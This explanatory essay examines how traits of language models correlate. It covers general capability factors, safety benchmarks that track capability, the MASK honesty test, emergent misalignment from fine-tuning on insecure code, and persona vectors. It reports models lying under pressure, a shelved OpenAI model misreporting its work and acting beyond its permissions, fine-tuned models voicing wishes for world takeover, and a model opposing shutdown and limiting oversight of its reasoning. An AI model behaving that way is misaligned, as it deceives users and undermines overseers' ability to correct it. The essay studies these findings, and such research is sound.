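Developers have released thousands of language models, and researchers can compare their test scores much as psychologists compare people's. If the models that are best at arithmetic also write the best code and tell the fewest lies, these traits are correlated among models. Most of the data concern capacities, because developers routinely publish scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method.

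### A general factor among models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The factors were reasoning (as in school maths problems), comprehension (as in summarizing a news article) and skill at predicting the next fragment of a text. Twenty-nine models are very few for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, but a second method that copes better with small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

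Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This makes sense because some of the text came from Twitter, and a model that has learned to write like a helpful assistant will be worse at predicting tweets.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Among people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

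Part of this difference is technical. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them thousands of questions and get scores with very little random error. On the six shortest tests, with at most 52 questions each, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the human figure. The tests were also less varied than a good IQ test. None involved spatial puzzles, and nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice battery, so the general factor may partly reflect skill at that kind of question.

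More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one dominant factor. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation in scores accounted for |
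|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors, of which the largest accounts for 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* put the share at 79% among frontier models, the most advanced available. The *ADELE technical blog* is more sceptical. It takes the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one as a sign that researchers are using too narrow a range of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough range for testing people.

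Krakauer thinks the general factor may now be breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models can't confirm this. The 64% figure is also close to what chance would produce. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variation on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways.

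The research organization Epoch AI has combined 39 benchmarks into one score, which it publishes as an index. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, this score predicts a model's benchmark results well but doesn't describe the model completely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what the score leaves out. Among benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half of the variation. A second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and bad at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

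### Does it mean what g means among people?

Even among people, a general factor doesn't show that a single capacity causes all the scores. A general factor among AI models calls for more caution because, as Krakauer points out, developers design each new model to beat earlier ones, train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and work to raise scores on benchmarks they know in advance.

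Suppose that, among the models released in any one year, skill at chess is unrelated to skill at French, and that scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Developers work on both skills, so the average score on each test rises by 10 points a year, from 10 in the first year to 50 in the fifth. The variance is 25 within each year and 200 between the yearly averages, so a researcher who pools equal numbers of models from all five years will find a correlation of 200 / (200 + 25) = 0.89. Chess and French would seem to depend on one ability, even though improving a model's chess never improved its French.

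Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as in the same subject. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates pushes such figures up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

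Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations between scores on 19 tasks. Size was measured by the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each score what size alone would predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

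Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for model size. A standard analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variation. An analysis that included size and let scores level off near the top of the scale gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But letting scores level off without including size produced almost the same two factors (41% and 37%), so including size doesn't seem to be what split the original factor. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original factor.

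Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. The "Claudiness" pattern slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result.

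These two worlds differ most in what happens to an ability that developers neglect. In the deep world, it would improve anyway. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they have difficulty finding a task that is unusual for it.

A general factor therefore summarizes models' scores well and helps predict how a new model will score on a familiar kind of test. It is less useful for predicting what a model could do if its developer had different priorities.

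### Safety tests that measure capability

In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, two tasks that seem to be about conduct rather than ability had loadings of about 1 on the reasoning factor, slightly higher than school maths problems did. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out the right answer to these questions instead of repeating a familiar wrong one. If so, a high score may show that a model reasons well without showing that it tends to be fair or truthful.

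*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks with the models' general capability and training compute. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both. A company could therefore raise its model's safety scores just by making the model more capable, then announce progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety researchers focus on goals that they can separate empirically from general gains in capability.

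Safety tests whose scores rise with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to consult, whatever the reason. But these tests can't show whether more capable models are more inclined to behave well, because a model needs skill to do well on them.

### What a model believes and what it says

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It treats a model's "belief" as what the model says when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. The test then gives the model a reason to say something else and compares the two answers. For example, a model might say in a neutral conversation that nobody can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The test might then make it the assistant of a travel company that advertises the wall as visible from there.

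This comparison produces separate scores for accuracy and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if it doesn't contradict its beliefs under pressure. A model that wrongly believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. A swindler who sells shares in a mine he thinks is empty is dishonest even if the mine turns out to contain copper.

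*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark, which has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some examples test whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims or write disinformation on request. Others involve well-known facts, like my example of the wall. In the remaining category, private instructions give the model facts but encourage it to tell the user something different. The researchers don't need to ask what the model believes in these cases, because the facts are already in its instructions.

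Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the leading models did well on older truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. This is the best evidence here that a propensity can be statistically separable from capacities among models, even though the capacities are closely linked to each other. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and later ones may differ.

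A low honesty score doesn't necessarily show that a model is inclined to deceive. A model that writes disinformation on request may just be obedient. Sorensen's definition also counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the speaker believes, so lying in this sense doesn't establish an intention to mislead.

The result also doesn't rule out an effect of size on honesty. Larger models might be better at following an instruction to lie but also better at recognizing that they should refuse. These effects could cancel out, as the contraceptive pill's two effects on blood clots might.

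### Moral judgement, size and effort

Larger models agree more closely with people about some moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. For example, they may have to choose between a child and an old man. Researchers have given language models similar dilemmas and calculated how far each model's pattern of choices is from the human pattern.

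*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found that, among models whose size was public, larger ones tended to make moral judgments closer to people's (the rank correlation between size and distance from human judgments was −0.54). Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with one to three billion. The pattern was less regular in some other model families.

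Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 configurations of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The distance D fell with size S according to the formula:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is therefore about 79% as far from people, since 10^(−0.10) = 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large, since 2^10 = 1,024. The formula accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially if they were small.

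The human pattern is an average of people's preferences, which could be mistaken. To match it, a model must predict or share common moral judgements, but no lives depend on its answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model would act on those judgements.

The correlation is hard to explain mainly because developers try to improve capability and conduct at the same time. They train a new model to solve harder problems, and they also train it to give answers people find acceptable, often with methods and data that other companies use too. Capability and good conduct could rise together without either affecting the other, like chess and French in the earlier example. Myers and Everett, who credit the link mostly to safety training, say that a capable model without that training doesn't show the same moral agreement.

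Takemoto's results weaken this explanation somewhat. The link with size remained after he allowed for differences between model families, and a developer usually trains the models in one family in similar ways, so the link can't be due only to some companies being more careful than others. But a company may put more work into its largest model. Larger models may also be better at predicting what people would choose because they are better at predicting what people write. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes that had received no training in good conduct, and models of the same size that had received different amounts of it.

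Differences in how much effort developers put into each trait can also hide a connection between traits. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This could happen if developers worked hard on accuracy and neglected honesty, even if training for honesty would have improved both.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, including "model laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

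The word "deception" comes from press reports of the tests, not from this statement. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't name.

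We can't tell how much of this was deception without knowing how the tests worked. A model can misreport its own work by mistake, as Shkolnikov's models did when they named secret choices they had never made. Cases where a model went beyond its scope are easier to interpret, because a model that uses a tool without permission has exceeded its authority whatever it was trying to do.

"Laziness" here means stopping before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, according to Jain, it is hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two tendencies may therefore be causally connected. Training that teaches a model to keep going when a program crashes could also teach it to keep going when it lacks permission. This is only one possibility, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

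OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shows a similar pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it strayed from safety rules in testing more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which draws on the news agency AFP. These results count against the idea that each more capable model will also behave better, though a few models from one company can't establish a general trend.

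Decisions like OpenAI's also affect the data. Outside researchers mostly compare released models, so a model shelved for bad conduct is likely to be missing from their samples. If companies are more cautious about releasing a badly behaved model when it is very capable, capability and good conduct will be more closely linked among released models than among all the models companies train.

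## What changes when one trait of a language model is trained

Comparing existing models can't show whether one trait affects another, because developers change so many things at once. A researcher can instead train a single model to behave differently in one respect and test whether its other traits change. Ding and colleagues did something similar when they taught three-year-olds about other people's beliefs and watched them start to lie. The method suits language models better than it suits children, because a researcher can copy a model exactly and train each copy differently.

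### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, in which an assistant answers a simple programming request with code that contains a security flaw. They then asked the models about other subjects. Some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. (A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want.)

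The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but reworded the requests to ask for it as teaching material for a computer security course. This model showed little of the broad misalignment. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for writing the code seemed to matter.

Most answers from the misaligned models were still acceptable. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

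The size of the effect varies between models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on the original data and asked each the eight questions 30 times. GPT-4o then scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
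| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3 on secure code lowered its score by 11 points, about a third of the 32 points it lost after fine-tuning on insecure code. Some of the damage to that model therefore came from the fine-tuning itself, regardless of whether the code was secure.

Training on bad advice has similar effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same field.

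It is less certain that training on insecure code causes more misalignment than training on insecure code presented as teaching material. Nadaf found the opposite in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the teaching version. Insecure code may cause more misalignment than the teaching version only in some models.

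Costa and Vicente also gave their four models 228 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Training on insecure code had made the models' conduct much worse, but none of them did detectably worse on these questions. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2 points lower, which could be chance.

Experiments on emergent misalignment change a model's conduct and then measure its ability. They show that a capable model can become worse behaved and stay capable, which is half of what Sternberg's test for causal separability requires. The other half would be a change that made a model more or less able while leaving its conduct alone. The experiments don't show whether a badly behaved model's conduct would change if it became more capable.

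### A model trained to say it is conscious

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which an assistant says it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested the model for 20 preferences that were absent from the examples.

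The largest changes concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy. The model's responses now expressed opposition to being shut down, having its parameters deleted and having its persona changed. They included requests for more independence and expressed discomfort with people monitoring the reasoning it writes before it answers. They also included claims that it deserved moral consideration and expressed a desire for memory that lasted across conversations. Its responses showed no clear change in desire for a body or in attitude to testers who try to make it misbehave.

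To test whether fine-tuning a model to say anything odd about itself would have similar effects, the researchers compared the model that claimed to be conscious with models trained to say that they were not conscious or that they were toasters. Preferences shifted much more in the model that claimed to be conscious. A model trained to say that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from that model, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the model had started to imitate a person.

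Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions, but less strongly. The effects were much stronger when the researchers only instructed GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, without training it. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, had several of the same preferences without extra training.

Chua and colleagues warn that a model's stated preferences don't always predict its behavior. In one of their behavioral tests, a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, and the model sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did this openly, and only because the user had asked it to contribute. The model also kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one.

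A commenter on the researchers' post suggested why claiming to be conscious would lead a model to ask for privacy. Many people believe that conscious beings matter morally, and that beings who matter morally have some right to life, freedom and privacy. A model that had learned these beliefs and described itself as conscious could infer that it has those rights too. If so, the traits appear together because an argument connects them, and a different argument might separate them. Researchers could test this by training a model to say that it is conscious but that consciousness gives an AI no moral claims.

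### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more general explanation of why training one trait changes others. The three work at Anthropic, and they credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. It has four steps:

1. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by and about a huge variety of people and fictional characters. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, it has to keep track of what he knows and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas.
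2. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to this character.
3. Each new training example works as evidence about the Assistant. It favours the kinds of character who would give that answer to that request.
4. The Assistant becomes more like those characters in general, including in ways that the example didn't show.

A programmer who puts a security flaw in a customer's program without being asked might be malicious. In the text that models learn from, malicious characters also threaten people and admire tyrants. A model trained on insecure code may therefore start doing these things too.

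An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 99% likely that the Assistant is honest and 1% likely that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves this kind of flaw in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. A single flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a probability of 34%. A second flawed program raises it to 96%. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, honest and malicious programmers are about equally likely to supply it, so the probability of malice stays at about 1%.

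Marks and colleagues think that fine-tuning resembles this kind of updating, though not exactly. The comparison still explains *inoculation prompting*, in which developers who have to train on examples of bad behaviour reword the requests to ask for that behaviour. The model still learns the behaviour, but its character changes much less. They compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would.

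Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, the number in the 1880s. The old names and the old count appear together in text because the same people wrote both. That was enough to link them in the model, even though knowing an old bird name doesn't cause anyone to get the number of states wrong.

If this account is right, a model inherits correlations between traits from its training text, and these may differ from the correlations among real people. For example, intelligence and the dark traits hardly correlate in psychologists' samples, but fiction has many brilliant villains. Models can also pick up traits from stories about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues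 think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI. Bostrom's paperclip maker is one such story, and it may have led language models to associate making paperclips with intelligent machines.

### Characters inside the network

Researchers have also looked for these characters inside the models. As a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A *persona vector* is a direction in which this state moves when the model displays a particular trait. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattering users and making things up. Pushing the state along one of these vectors made the model display the corresponding trait. Prompts and training data moved the state along the same vectors, which suggests that instructing a model to be evil and training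 it on bad examples work in partly the same way.

Miles Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad examples. It also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. The training seems to have drawn on a kind of character the model could already represent.

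Vetter and colleagues extended this work to four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Strengthening it made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning on bad advice had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt: dreams of being worshipped by the whole world, rigid moral rules for men and women, and calls for mass action. The word "misalignment" may therefore cover several different things too.

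Nadaf tried to stop fine-tuning from reaching the bad character at all. The model's state consisted of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in the model's state had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code and sport, and summarized the differences in each field with four directions, which together define a *subspace*. The subspaces for different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model represented a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in similar ways.

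Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing the shared persona subspace from its state. Misaligned answers on other subjects fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, raised misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while almost all its answers remained coherent.

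The model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, as its tendency to give the bad advice it was being trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. As Nadaf acknowledges, giving reckless advice in one field may simply be part of being a reckless character. The scale was also based on the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would have lowered the measures of both narrow and broad bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that the two depend on something in common, but no evidence that a model can have one without the other.

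The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model after its bad training, misaligned answers fell by only about a third. The trained model may have had other ways of producing them, or the later removal may have been less effective.

### How much does the persona account explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character accounts for. They describe several views of what else might be involved:

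- On the *operating system* view, the model only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. All goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters.
- On the *router* view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. The choices might keep users talking for longer, for example, even if none of the characters had that goal.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.
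- On the *actor* view, another humanlike character is playing the Assistant and may distort the part.
- On the *narrative* view, the model simulates a whole story, which could be one in which a helpful assistant goes bad without ever having planned to.

On the router view, a system could mislead its users even if none of the characters it simulates lies. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to simulate a lying version of Alice. But it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics, and Bob would be telling the truth when he said he knew nothing about them. Someone who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss this deception.

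One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes when it is continuing a user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Claude would get a question about dice. If it landed tails, Claude would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In such tests, the pre-trained model from which Claude was made usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Supporters of the shoggoth view could say that the model itself has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating system view could say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think this evidence is enough to tell which view is right.

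Costa and Vicente argue that training a model on bad examples also damages its ability to simulate different characters. They had models answer 30 questions about morality, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. So training on bad examples may make the Assistant nastier and also make the model portray all its characters more crudely. But much of the inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, so that part isn't specific to bad examples.

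Stories about villains pose another difficulty for the persona account. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change their behaviour. A defender of the persona account can reasonably reply that a villainous answer from the Assistant is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain is not. But the rewriting changed the wording as well as the format, so we don't know which of them mattered.

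### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that harmless training examples can cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. The lower the probability the model gave the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, while the model lost little general knowledge.

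The researchers think the cause is a conflict between what the model says and what it still represents as true. To test this, they picked 12 recent facts that the model believed and trained it on a false version of each, using two sets of examples. In the first set, the assistant asserted the falsehood and never admitted it was false. The second set described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The second set made the model believe the falsehood more and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

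The persona account could explain this result too. In books and news reports, people who keep saying what they know to be false tend to have other vices, while those who are sincerely mistaken need not. On this reading, language models link dishonesty to other bad traits, much as readers of a story would. But persona vectors didn't help to predict the difference, because they indicated about the same amount of dishonesty in both sets of examples, even though one did more damage. Until researchers can measure the relevant traits well enough to predict such results, it will be too easy to explain them by character afterwards.

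### Models that misdescribe themselves

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a model that behaves harmfully also describes itself as harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They counted a question as answered harmfully if any of the ten answers was harmful. They also showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. The last two columns show how often the models, including versions of a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the harmful one.

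| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer (Qwen) | Chose the harmful description (Qwen) | Chose the harmful description (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

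The version trained on bad security advice gave harmful answers to almost every question at least once, yet always said it resembled the well-behaved AI. In another test, which gave similar results, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The version trained on risky financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

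Harmful behaviour and an accurate description of it are therefore causally separable in these models, but only partly. When the models rated their own misalignment from 0 to 1, the three that chose the well-behaved AI gave themselves 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

The training may have changed how these models answered questions without changing most of what they had learned to say about themselves, so they weren't necessarily lying. A preliminary look at the models' internal states supports this explanation, since the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles. Whether or not they were lying, asking a model if it is well behaved is a poor way to find out, and psychologists who measure manipulativeness with questionnaires have the same problem.

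The persona account fits both patterns, because a villain who admits to villainy and a swindler who calls himself honest are both familiar characters. But it didn't predict either pattern. To make a prediction, someone would have to say in advance which examples will produce which character. Weckauff and colleagues don't yet know why bad medical advice produces the villain and bad legal advice produces the swindler.

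### The parts of cooperation

The models that claimed to be conscious remained "cooperative and helpful", according to the original study. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, asked whether this cooperativeness is a single trait. They trained five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" as though they had feelings and a will of their own. Because extra training of any kind tends to make such models slightly worse at other tasks, they compared each model with a copy trained to answer the same questions as coldly as possible.

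They then measured several things that a cooperative assistant might do. All five expressive models committed to a clear answer more often than the cold models did. They also gave more correct answers on a test in which users sometimes suggested a wrong one. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the expressive versions of Llama and Gemma changed their answers more often than the cold versions did, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference. All five expressive models also did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, so training that makes a model better at resisting a user's mistakes can also make it worse at avoiding common ones.

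All these differences were small. The largest increase in correct answers was 1.6 percentage points. Llama changed its answers 2.9 points more often, which was well beyond the variation between training runs, but Gemma's increase of 1.6 points was not. The evidence that reactions to a challenge depend on the model family therefore comes mainly from Llama. Because the expressive models were compared with cold ones, it is also hard to say which training had the effect. Training Llama to express feelings may have made it change its answers more often, or training it to be cold may have made it change them less often.

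### What a finished model can't show

These experiments all used models that had already been through pre-training and post-training, so, like studies of adults with brain damage, they reveal little about how traits develop. Even if fine-tuning shows that a finished model links insecure code to cruelty, other capable models might not.

Fine-tuning may even exaggerate such links between traits. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are very little compared with a model's earlier training, and the easiest way for the model to fit them may be to reuse a character it can already simulate. Marks and colleagues expect this kind of reuse. They also note that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate, and so without characters to draw on. A language model that spent much longer earning rewards on tasks unlike anything people write about might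 also develop goals without drawing on a character. We might then learn little about its traits from those that go together in human characters. Marks and colleagues say they noticed no such change in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they think it could still happen.

The result may also depend on the training method. Chua and colleagues used short questions and answers to train a finished model to claim to be conscious, whereas a company might teach a model about its own nature through long documents or repeated feedback. Claude models have similar preferences, but Chua and colleagues consider this only very tentative evidence that their result doesn't depend on their method.

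Most of these experiments also cannot show when a link was formed. Nadaf took the persona subspace from a post-trained model, so it could have formed during either pre-training or post-training. There is some evidence for pre-training. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks how far a model is behaving like an AI assistant, and it was already present in models that had only been pre-trained, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

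Changing the pre-training text is a more direct test. In a 2026 study, Cameron Tice and colleagues increased the share of pre-training text that described AI systems behaving badly, and the finished assistant behaved worse. When they added descriptions of AI systems behaving well, it behaved better. However, they changed how often a trait appeared in the text, not which other traits appeared with it.

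Nadaf suggests removing the correlations between traits from the training text. Researchers could pre-train a model on documents in which careless and dishonest programmers are as kind as careful, honest ones. If the persona account is right, training that model to write insecure code should make it a worse programmer without changing its opinion of dictators.

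## Forecasts about AI that assumed traits come together or apart

Long before anyone could fine-tune a language model, people predicted what machines would and wouldn't be able to do. Many of these predictions assumed that certain traits do or don't go together, so what happened later is evidence about those assumptions. The evidence is limited because people mostly remember forecasts that were bold or badly wrong, and because a forecast can fail even if its assumption was sound.

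### Conversation and reason

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes predicted that no machine would ever hold a conversation. He allowed that a machine might cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but he thought it could never arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even a very stupid person can. He believed that conversation requires reason, which no arrangement of mechanical parts could provide.

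Language models have refuted the prediction that no machine could hold a conversation, but it's unclear which assumption behind it was wrong. Perhaps conversation doesn't require reason, or perhaps an arrangement of parts can reason. The models of the early 2020s were evidence for the first explanation, since they wrote fluently but often failed at simple logic. Later models reason much better, which supports the second. Both could be true if fluency needs little reasoning and a machine can acquire fluency first and reasoning later.

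### Chess and poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't hold a conversation, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

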